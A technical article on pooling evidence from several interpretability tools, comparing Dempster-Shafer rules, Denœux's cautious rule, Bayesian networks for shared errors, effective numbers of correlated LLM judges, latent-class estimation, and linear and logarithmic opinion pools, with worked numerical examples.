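Shafer replied that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to this puzzle. A belief function depends on a compatibility relation, which specifies which answers to one question can go with which answers to another. In his standard example, a witness called Betty reports that a tree has fallen on a car. If she is reliable, a tree fell, and if she isn't, nothing follows from her report. The relation between her reliability and the tree exists only because of what she reported, so it is transitory. In the puzzle, the relation between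 the victim's identity and the guard's possible answers holds before the guard speaks, so it is permanent. Shafer allowed at most one of the belief functions being combined to rest on a permanent relation.

Pearl answered that no one in the literature had needed this distinction before, and that he could find no workable test for it. Even Betty's case has a permanent part, because whatever she reports, she could be unreliable and the tree could still have fallen. He invited Shafer to supply a test that would exclude the prisoners example without excluding practical uses of the theory. Such a test would also matter for interpretability, because researchers usually know how a mechanism relates to the results a tool can give before they run the tool.

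Pearl also asked why anyone should carry belief functions through a long calculation if a decision needs ordinary probabilities at the end. Smets converted belief functions to probabilities by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members, which he called the pignistic transformation. In the localisation case, this gives h2 a probability of 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.69. Pearl preferred to turn belief functions into likelihoods and combine them with a prior. With the plausibilities of 0.4, 1 and 0.3 as likelihoods and equal priors for the three locations, h2 has a posterior probability of 1/1.7 = 0.59.

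Pearl's approach seems better for interpretability. Likelihoods can also support h1 and h2 as a set without favoring either, by making a finding equally probable under both. Investigators can estimate these likelihoods from test models. The pignistic transformation divides the undecided support equally, even if one location is known to be far more common than the others.

### A cautious rule for overlapping evidence

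Three tools may share prompts, gradients or training data, so assuming that their evidence is distinct remains a problem. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) lists Denœux's cautious rule among the alternatives for sources that aren't distinct.

To apply the cautious rule, the investigator converts each finding to a weight, w = 1 − s, where s is the support the finding gives to a single set. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights that different findings give to the same set, whereas the cautious rule keeps only the smallest. The weights for H are 2/3 from the probe, 1/4 from attribution and 1/3 from circuit tracing. The smallest is 1/4, so the belief in H is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

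The main advantage is that repeated findings add no support. Ten successful probes on neighbouring layers still give 0.33, the same as one probe, whereas the certainty-factor formula raised the value to 0.98. Denœux also proves that if two sources share some evidence and each has some of its own, the shared part counts only once. The result still doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the findings.

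The value 0.75 can also be derived by treating each line of support as an event, as *Every pooling rule has its world* does (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026). If nothing is known about how the events depend on each other, the probability that at least one occurs can be as low as the largest single probability and as high as the sum of the probabilities, capped at 1. For H, the range is 0.75 to 1. The cautious rule gives the lower bound, which is correct if the weaker proofs are sound only when the strongest one is.

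This rule ignores corroboration. Attribution alone gives 0.75, so the probe and circuit tracing add nothing, even if they are completely independent of it. With the prior of 0.2, the probability of H is 0.50, the same as from attribution by itself. An investigator who always used this rule could stop after the strongest finding in favour of a claim.

The cautious rule's protection is also incomplete, because it takes the smaller weight only where two findings support the same set. In the localisation case, attribution supports {h1, h2} and patching supports {h2, h3}, so the rule has no weights to compare and gives h2 the same 0.42 as Dempster's rule. If both tools used a faulty set of prompts, the cautious rule would not correct for it. Denœux shows that for some more complicated mass functions, the cautious rule can even give a more committed result than the unscaled version of Dempster's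 rule.

An investigator who knows which findings overlap doesn't have to combine all the findings the same way. For example, if attribution and circuit tracing share gradients while the probe uses separate data, it would make sense to combine the first two cautiously and then add the probe with Dempster's rule, which gives 1 − 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.83.

Tammet and colleagues go further for two lines of support, c₁ and c₂, that rely on the same uncertain premise. If the premise holds with probability s, the chance that at least one line succeeds is

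c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s

Suppose attribution and circuit tracing both require the gradients to be trustworthy, and the investigator gives this a probability of 0.8. Their combined support is 0.75 + 0.67 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.79, compared with 0.92 if they shared no assumptions. Adding the probe raises the 0.79 to 0.86.

| Assumption about the three findings | Belief in H | Probability of H with the prior of 0.2 |
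|---|---|---|
| All distinct | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Attribution and tracing share a premise of probability 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Attribution and tracing combined cautiously, probe distinct | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| All combined cautiously | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The findings are identical in every row, so the difference between an even chance and four in five comes entirely from the investigator's assumption about overlap. None of these rules can measure that overlap, so the investigator has to estimate it from knowledge of how the tools work, or by counting how often they go wrong together on models where the truth is known.

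## Bayesian pooling when tools share errors

Multiplying the three separate likelihood ratios gave 1.5 × 4 × 3 = 18 and a probability of 0.82 for H. That answer is right only if the tools err independently. Bayes' theorem holds without independence, but it requires the investigator to weigh each new finding given the earlier ones.

### Weighing each finding given the earlier ones

The chain rule of probability splits the likelihood ratio of three findings, e₁, e₂ and e₃, into three factors:

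P(e₁ | H) / P(e₁ | not H)

× P(e₂ | e₁, H) / P(e₂ | e₁, not H)

× P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, H) / P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, not H)

This holds no matter how the tools depend on each other. If they are conditionally independent, the earlier findings drop out of the second and third factors, which leaves the simple product used so far.

Suppose that after a positive attribution score, circuit tracing reports a path with probability 0.72 if H is true and 0.60 if H is false, while the probe still errs independently of both. These figures must be consistent with each tool's original rates. When H is true, attribution is positive in 0.8 of cases, so both tools are positive in 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. Tracing's hit rate is 0.6, so the remaining 0.024 must come from the 0.2 of cases where attribution is negative, and tracing reports a path in 0.024/0.2 = 0.12 of those. When H is false, both tools are positive in 0.2 × 0.60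 = 0.12 of cases. Tracing's false-positive rate is 0.2, which leaves 0.08 for the cases where attribution is negative, and tracing reports a path in 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 of those. All of these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the figures are consistent.

The third ratio is now 0.72/0.60 = 1.2 instead of 3. The product falls to 1.5 × 4 × 1.2 = 7.2, the posterior odds to 1.8, and the probability of H to 0.64. The order in which the results are considered doesn't change the product. If the trace comes first, it has its full ratio of 3, but a positive attribution score then has a ratio of only 0.96/0.60 = 1.6, so the two together still contribute 4.8.

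The same figures give the right answer for every combination of results from the two tools. In every row of the next table, the probe has recovered the opinion.

| Attribution | Tracing | Ratio for the pair | Probability of H | If the tools were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Path | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Positive | No path | 2.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Negative | Path | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
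| Negative | No path | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Assuming independence makes agreement look too conclusive in both directions. It also gives tracing too much say when the two disagree.

If a trace adds nothing to a positive attribution score, its ratio is 1 and the probability of H is 0.60. The cautious rule also gives 0.60 when it combines only these two tools. If the tools are independent, the probability is 0.82. An investigator who knows that the tools share some errors, but not how many, could reasonably report the range from 0.60 to 0.82.

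### A belief network with a node for the fault

Conditional ratios give the right total but don't explain why the tools make errors together, whereas a belief network can include the reason. In the version Heckerman describes, each node is an uncertain variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the second may depend directly on the first. A missing arrow represents a conditional independence. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of each node's probability given the nodes that point to it.

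For the running example, draw arrows from H to the probe, attribution and tracing. Add a node F for a gradient artefact, a fault that makes the opinion's tokens look influential whether or not they are, with arrows to attribution and tracing only. One more arrow, from attribution to tracing, covers whatever else the two share, such as a tendency to miss weak effects together. The network then stands for this product:

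P(H) × P(F) × P(probe | H) × P(attribution | H, F) × P(tracing | attribution, H, F)

It needs 16 numbers, while a full table for five yes-or-no variables needs 31.

Suppose the fault occurs in one case in nine, whether or not H is true, and always makes both tools report a finding. When the fault is absent, each tool gives a false alarm with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each tool's false-alarm rate is then 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2, and both give a false alarm together with probability 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the fault accounts exactly for the overlap when H is false. When H is true, the probability that both tools report a finding is still 0.576. In 1,000 cases, all three tools report a finding in about 161, which divide up as follows.

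| | Fault present | Fault absent |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 20.0 | 83.7 |
| H false | 53.3 | 4.3 |

H is true in 103.7 of these cases, or 64%, as before. But the probability of the fault has risen from 0.11 to 0.45, because the fault is a good explanation of why both tools reported something.

An investigator could test for the artefact by replacing the opinion with a neutral sentence of the same length and checking whether both tools still pick out those tokens. If the test reveals the fault, the probability of H drops to 20/73.3 = 0.27, the same as with the probe alone, because the fault explains away the other two findings. If the test rules the fault out, the probability rises to 83.7/88 = 0.95. This is higher than the 0.82 for independent tools because the original false-alarm rates of 0.2 included the fault, and each tool's rate without it is 0.1.

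A real test would make mistakes too. If it detects the fault 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, the probability of H is 0.35 after one result and 0.89 after the other. Either result still changes the probability much more than the trace did, so checking a suspected fault may well be a better use of time than running another gradient-based tool.

Modeling flawed prompts would require a node with arrows to all three tools. If the flaw made every finding appear whether or not H was true, discovering the flaw would return the probability of H to its prior of 0.2. The discovery would also lower the probability of any other claim the investigator had tested with the same prompts.

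### Where shared errors come from

Gradients are the most obvious source of shared error. Edge attribution patching and many attribution scores rely on the same gradients, so both miss the effect of an input that matters when its gradient is close to zero.

Datasets are another source of shared error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task's prompts also works on another, and lists seven pairs of variants, out of 136, in which the transfer failed in both directions. These failures are a small fraction, but they show that a circuit can reflect the prompts as well as the task. A probe trained on the same prompts could have learned the same quirk.

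A sparse autoencoder or similar network learns a set of features, called a feature dictionary, and an error in that dictionary can affect several results at once. An autoencoder readout and a circuit graph built on the same features are hardly separate evidence that the features are real. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained with different random seeds produce different sets of features. Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary is therefore a useful check, though both dictionaries still come from the same kind of training.

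Sometimes one tool is built on another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits to a probe's score instead of to the next-token logit. The score is θ·x, where x is the residual stream and θ is the direction the probe has learned, and the resulting graph shows which features made a concept such as toxicity detectable in a given prompt. If a probe meant to detect the user's opinion has instead learned to detect the position of an option, the graph will presumably explain quite accurately how the model represents position, and so would seem to confirm the probe while repeating its mistake.

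Such a graph also gives little evidence about H. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues switched off the features that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity probe. The probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next token never changed. Switching off the features that appeared only in the graph for the token changed the token every time and barely moved the score. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases. The graph traced towards the token is the relevant one for a claim about what the model's answer depends on.

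Several tools can also fail together because of how the model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the output. Any method that disables one pathway at a time may then miss all of them. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, mention that an important behaviour may not correspond to any stable internal representation, in which case probes and sparse autoencoders would probably both fail.

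Dung and Mai, who were mainly interested in layers of protection, show how much independence matters. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent and 0.1 if their failures coincide perfectly.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of information when observations resemble each other. Take n results with the same variance σ², where every pair has the same correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent results:

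n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. It approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so tools with a correlation of 0.5 never provide more evidence than two independent ones, however many there are.

In the running example, the false alarms of attribution and tracing have a correlation of (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and their hits have almost the same correlation. Together, the two tools count as 2/1.5, or about 1.33, independent tools. If the results of probes on ten neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9, the ten probes would count as about 1.1 independent tools.

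The best measurements of this kind come from language models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

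Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten smaller judges counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4. The correlation between the errors of leading and smaller models was 0.07, and adding five smaller judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. An investigator choosing another interpretability tool might learn more from a mediocre one that works differently than from a good one of the same kind as those already used.

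The formula assumes that all sources are equally good and all pairs are equally correlated. The correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second estimate that didn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same result, 2.16. The equal-correlation assumption fails in the running example because the probe is independent of the other two tools.

The effective number also describes the variance of an average, not the probability that a verdict is correct. The three leading models, with an effective number of 1.4 judges, reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed group of eleven, with an effective number of 3.8, reached 91.5%. An average correlation doesn't capture the pattern of errors either. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions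 became less reliable.

The formula applies directly to likelihood ratios if the tools' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, equal correlations and the same average shift when H is true. The expected logarithm of the joint ratio is then n_eff times that of a single tool's ratio. As a rough guide, the ten probes with a correlation of 0.9 would have a joint ratio of 1.5 to the power 1.1, or about 1.6, compared with 58 if they were assumed independent. For two or three tools with known overlaps, conditional ratios are more reliable.

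### Estimating the overlap from models with known answers

The most direct way to measure dependence is to run all the tools on the same planted-behaviour models. For each pair of tools, the investigator counts how often both report H, only one does, or neither does, using one table for models where H is true and another for models where it is false. The tables must be separate because good tools will agree across a mixed collection even if their errors are independent.

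*AuditBench* (2026) provides a suitable collection of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, along with code for testing tools on them. The published comparison measured how well an AI investigator did with different sets of tools, but anyone could use the models to tabulate how often tools find or miss the same behaviours.

The 0.60 figure is hard to estimate from a small sample because it requires models where H is false but attribution still gives a positive score. Only about four of 20 models where H is false would qualify. If tracing returned a path in two of those four, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0.07 to 0.93, which is too wide to be much use.

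With 500 such models, attribution would give about 100 false alarms. If tracing also gave a false alarm in 60 of those cases, the interval for its conditional false-alarm rate would be roughly 0.50 to 0.70. With the corresponding hit rate fixed at 0.72, tracing's conditional ratio would lie between 1.03 and 1.44, and the probability of H between 0.61 and 0.68. For H, individual prompts sorted by the direct test can supply this many cases with less effort than whole models.

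### Estimating it without known answers

Medicine often has several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Latent-class methods treat the patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate every test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. In the notation used here, if H is true in a proportion π of cases and the tools are conditionally independent, two tools with hit rates h₁ and h₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ both report a finding with probability

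πh₁h₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

Each of the other three patterns has a similar expression. The method estimates π and the rates as the values that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

Two tools in one population give too little information, because there are five unknowns and only three free frequencies. Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second population, which gives six unknowns and six free frequencies. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses their approach and lists its assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same accuracy in both, and the tests are conditionally independent. The second assumption would already be doubtful for interpretability tools, because audit success on the *AuditBench* models varied greatly with the training method.

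Dawid and Skene's method, which researchers often use to combine labels from many people, handles more sources. One can start by provisionally treating the majority vote as the truth, estimate each source's error rates against it, use those rates to recompute the probability of each possible answer, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) observes that most later extensions add details such as item difficulty but still assume some form of conditional independence.

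When errors are correlated, these methods treat agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose an investigator applies the three tools to a very large number of cases like the running example, with the overlap described above, and never learns the true answers. The eight possible patterns of results give seven free frequencies, and the latent-class model has seven unknowns. Solving for the unknowns gives the following.

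| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: hit rate and false-alarm rate | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.62 |
| Attribution: hit rate and false-alarm rate | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.99 and 0.05 |
| Tracing: hit rate and false-alarm rate | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.73 and 0.10 |
| Proportion of cases where H is true | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Probability of H after all three findings | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Attribution and tracing agree so often that the method treats their shared answer as the truth. This makes attribution look almost perfect and makes the probe, the one tool with separate errors, look worse than it is. The estimates also reproduce all eight frequencies exactly, so the data don't reveal the problem. More data of the same kind would just make the investigator more confident in 0.99.

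With a fourth tool, there are more observed frequencies than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so the extra ones can be used to check it, but the checks work badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of them correlated among patients with the disease, and fitted a model that assumed independence. One common check compares the observed correlation of each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts. It flagged the correlated pair only 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 64.9% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate the hit rates of the correlated tests, typically by about nine percentage points.

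The pooling model can include this dependence. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, gave each simulated patient a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that made four related tests more or less likely to be positive together. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, while allowing for dependence that wasn't there reduced precision only slightly. They therefore recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. But their simulation included a fifth test whose errors were independent of the rest, and the model specified which one it was. An investigator whose tools all use the same prompts has no tool known to have independent errors.

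Kohli's results suggest better estimates of each source's accuracy wouldn't solve the problem of shared errors. Weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. For interpretability, these examples would again be models or prompts with known answers.

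### When a second argument lowers confidence

Engineers who certify safety-critical software sometimes build a multi-legged argument, in which two separate lines of evidence support the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a belief network to find out how much the second leg adds to confidence in the claim. They examined the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The two legs were a long series of failure-free tests and a formal proof that the software meets its specification.

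The testing leg depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct, and the proof leg depends on the specification. Someone who misunderstood what the system should do may have got both wrong, so doubts about the two are likely to be related. Littlewood and Wright assumed, pessimistically, that a faulty oracle never detects a failure and that any software passes a proof against a faulty specification.

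In one favourable case, each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together reduced it to 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 0.014.

Another case went the wrong way:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Proof only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

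Each leg supports the claim on its own, but adding the successful proof to the successful tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%. This happens because software in this example is very rarely perfect, and a proof against a correct specification almost never passes imperfect software. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, so the successful proof raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. A wrong specification makes a faulty oracle more likely, and if the oracle is faulty, the 10,006 successful tests provide no evidence for the claim.

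Littlewood and Wright found this case by a numerical search, and they admit that some of its values don't look like what a real expert would believe. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. They also searched for the opposite case, in which successful tests lower the confidence produced by a proof, and didn't find one.

The running example can produce a milder version with its original rates. Suppose tracing reports a path only when attribution is positive, and the two tools always give false alarms together when H is false. After a positive attribution score, a path then appears with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if H is true and 1 if H is false. The ratio is 0.75, so the trace lowers the probability of H from 0.60 to 0.53, below the range given earlier. Alone, the trace would have supported H with a ratio of 3. Overlap this complete is unlikely, but it shows that shared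 errors can make a supporting finding count against H, not just make it redundant.

Similar questions arise in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), high confidence in even the basic claims of such a case will probably be very hard to reach. The paper leaves open whether several diverse sub-arguments would help. Littlewood and Wright's results suggest that they often would, but less than if they were independent.

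### Three ways of pooling in a working system

Evidence on whether the choice of pooling method matters in practice comes from Pathfinder, an expert system that diagnosed lymph node diseases from what a pathologist saw under the microscope. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. In a study from the 1980s, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013) ran the same 24 cases through three methods, all based on one expert's probabilities.

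The first method was naive Bayes. The second multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease against all the others, as MYCIN's parallel formula in effect does, so it needed the same stronger independence assumption. The third was a home-made variant of Dempster-Shafer theory. The expert rated from 0 to 10 how well each result matched his own beliefs, without being told which method had produced it. Heckerman also compared the diagnoses with the diagnosis that would be best for the patient according to the expert's probabilities.

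| Method | Expert's average rating | Best diagnosis chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 |
| Multiplied likelihood ratios | 7.33 | 17 of 24 |
| Dempster-Shafer variant | 0.03 | 12 of 24 |

Using the third method instead of the first was as bad for a patient as an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of death, based on how the expert valued the possible errors.

This was not a fair test of Dempster-Shafer theory, because the variant took the probability of a disease given each single feature as the support for that disease, and so counted the prior again with every feature. It also ignored evidence against a disease. Heckerman calls the approach fraught with difficulties and presents it partly as a warning. The difference between the first two methods is less certain, since the ratings came from one expert and the result is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

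The five cases in which the expert preferred multiplied ratios to naive Bayes are the most relevant here. Heckerman thinks that some features in these cases were subtly dependent, so naive Bayes counted the same evidence twice and became too confident. Multiplying ratios also overcounted, but it tends to flatten the differences between diseases, and the two errors partly cancelled.

Pathfinder's developers had already dealt with the obvious dependencies by merging features. For example, the size and distribution of an area of dead tissue are closely related, so the developers combined them into one feature with four values. The same remedy suits interpretability tools. The first table in this section in effect merges attribution and tracing into a single finding with four possible results. Each result has its own ratio, which the investigator can then multiply by the probe's ratio.

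### Whether the numbers are only guesses

A belief network needs guesses for figures such as 0.72 and 0.60, but multiplying the separate ratios requires guesses about the same quantities. Giving the trace its full ratio of 3 assumes that a path appears after a false alarm from attribution with probability 0.2, no more often than usual. For two tools that share gradients, 0.2 is probably a worse guess than 0.60.

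Heckerman points out that people find it much easier to judge which things are independent than to estimate probabilities, which is why the builder of a network draws the graph first. An investigator may not know how often a gradient artefact occurs but still know that it could affect attribution and tracing but not the probe. The numbers can be added later and improved with practice. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), Heckerman recounts how Pathfinder's expert later reassessed every probability in the system, paying close attention to unlikely events. For interpretability tools, the corresponding figures are the rates of joint false alarms, which are small and have a large effect on the verdict.

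Working backwards from the decision also helps. Suppose the investigator will act only if the probability of H is at least 0.75, which means odds of 3. The probe and attribution bring the odds to 1.5, so the trace needs a conditional ratio of at least 2. If tracing agrees with a correct attribution score with probability 0.72, it must agree with a false one with probability 0.36 or less. An investigator who can't estimate that second probability precisely may still be confident that it is above or below 0.36. If not, they know to run an experiment that measures how often tracing agrees with false attribution scores.

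Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because a network can't contain a node its builder never imagined. Littlewood and Wright warn that the ease of computing with belief networks can create unwarranted confidence in the results. A crude precaution is to add a node for an unknown fault that would make every tool report a finding whether or not H is true. If this fault has probability 0.05, all the tools will report a finding together at least 5% of the time when H is false, so their joint likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20. With a prior of 0.2, the probability of H then can't exceed about 0.83, however many tools agree.

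## Averaging scores across tools

Conditional likelihood ratios depend on how often tools go wrong together, which few investigators have measured. Averaging the tools' results is simpler, but it can give a very different answer from multiplying likelihood ratios. In the running example, the three findings separately give probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.43 for H. Their average is 0.40, whereas multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the findings were independent gives 0.82.

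The average is lower than the 0.50 from attribution alone, although all three findings support H. An average lies between the lowest and highest scores, so a weak finding pulls it down even when that finding supports H. For example, averaging attribution's 0.50 with the probe's 0.27 gives 0.39.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

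The weights are not negative and add up to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which for a yes-or-no claim is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The three findings give odds of 0.375, 1 and 0.75. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the cube root of their product, 0.655, and the probability is again 0.40.

The two pools agree here because none of the probabilities is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example where they differ. If one source gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool is 0.25. The logarithmic pool is the better choice if the 0.001 is well founded. If it comes from a badly calibrated tool, the linear pool reduces its effect on the combined probability.

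With several hypotheses, the logarithmic pool can also combine partial knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a case that can be adapted to the three mechanisms from Zadeh's example. Suppose one analyst gives copying a probability of 0.0004 and splits the rest equally between suppression and misreading, while another gives suppression 0.0004 and splits the rest equally between copying and misreading. Only misreading remains plausible to both analysts. The logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 0.95, while the linear pool gives it only 0.50.

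Only the logarithmic pool commutes with Bayesian updating, meaning that it gives the same result whether we update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two analysts give H probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they update first, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.94, and the linear pool gives 0.72. If they pool first, the linear pool gives 0.5, which the new result raises to 0.80. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 in either order.

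Updating before or after taking a weighted geometric average of the sources gives the same result only if the weights add up to 1. Updating each source first multiplies the pooled odds by the likelihood ratio λ raised to the sum of the weights, whereas updating after pooling multiplies them by λ. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) also cites a converse result, that no other kind of pool has this property if the pooled value for each hypothesis depends, apart from rescaling, only on the hypothesis and the values the sources gave it.

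The linear pool has a different advantage in that its probabilities add up consistently. Suppose one analyst assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to early attention heads, middle attention heads and middle feedforward blocks, and another assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The linear pool gives attention heads a total of 0.55, whether one pools the two kinds of head separately or together. The logarithmic pool gives 0.58 if one pools them separately and 0.60 if one pools them together. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula has both advantages. This drawback of the logarithmic pool doesn't arise for a single claim such as H.

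### When averaging wastes evidence

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right method depends on whether the sources have the same information. If several experts have studied the same information and all give a claim 0.9, the group should also give it 0.9. If each expert reached 0.9 from a low prior using separate private information, the group knows more than any member and should go above 0.9. They recommend the logarithmic pool for shared information and multiplication for private information. They defend the linear pool only as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions.

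Averaging is appropriate when the scores come from three people reading the same circuit graph, or when they are noisy estimates of one attribution score. It loses evidence when a probe, an attribution method and a circuit tracer each add something new. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.20 and three independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 4. Each finding alone would raise H to 0.50, so their average would also be 0.50, but together they would justify 0.94. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that averaging different forecasts distorts the forecasters' information and produces too little confidence.

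An investigator who multiplies evidence from several tools must count the prior only once. Each of the three posterior odds includes the prior odds of 0.25, so their product of 0.28 counts the prior three times and would put the probability of H at 0.22. Dividing the product by 0.25² removes the two extra copies and gives the correct odds of 4.5.

Dietrich and List admit that many cases lie between fully shared and fully private information. One way to handle them is to count the prior once and raise each likelihood ratio to a power between 1/3 and 1.

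| Weight on each of the three findings | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (logarithmic pool) | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.68 | 7.2 | 0.64 |
| 1 (independent evidence) | 18 | 0.82 |

The middle row reproduces the previous section's result for tools with shared errors. Its three weights of 0.68 add up to about 2, so the three findings count as roughly two independent findings of average strength. But an investigator needs to know the overlap to calculate the 0.68. One who picks 1/3 to avoid estimating the overlap is in effect assuming that the three findings count as no more than one.

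### Averaging circuits

The best experiments on averaging in interpretability concern circuits. Most methods for finding a circuit score every connection in the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. Researchers can therefore average several methods' scores for each connection and build a circuit from the averages.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for comparing such methods. It keeps a circuit's activations as they are, replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures m, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the contrasting prompt's answer. A circuit's faithfulness is

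f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A faithfulness (f) of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the correct answer, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. The benchmark computes f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarises the curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

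A circuit that favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does gets a better CPR score but a worse CMD score. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including components that work against the correct answer.

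Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered circuits built from averaged scores in a competition based on this benchmark. The scores came from edge attribution patching and two variants that use integrated gradients, one varying the inputs and the other the activations. They tried the mean, weighted mean, minimum and maximum of the three scores, and the plain mean worked best.

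Taking the minimum of the methods' scores for each connection gives the intersection of their circuits, because a connection is kept only if every method scores it above the threshold. Taking the maximum gives the union, because one score above the threshold is enough. If three methods score a connection 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the connection is dropped under the minimum but kept under the maximum and the mean.

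The intersection of several circuits is uninformative if each circuit contains the next smaller one, because it is then just the smallest circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026), which combines the circuits that one method finds under different settings, notes this problem and therefore uses settings that prune different parts of the graph. Requiring more agreement produces a smaller and more stable circuit, but it accounts for less of the model's behaviour.

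Mondorf and colleagues also used edge pruning, a slower method that trains a number between 0 and 1 for how much of each connection to keep. They started this training from the scores of the input-based variant, which is called a warm start. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also runs attribution first, but it discards low-scoring connections before pruning starts, so pruning cannot recover a connection that attribution missed.

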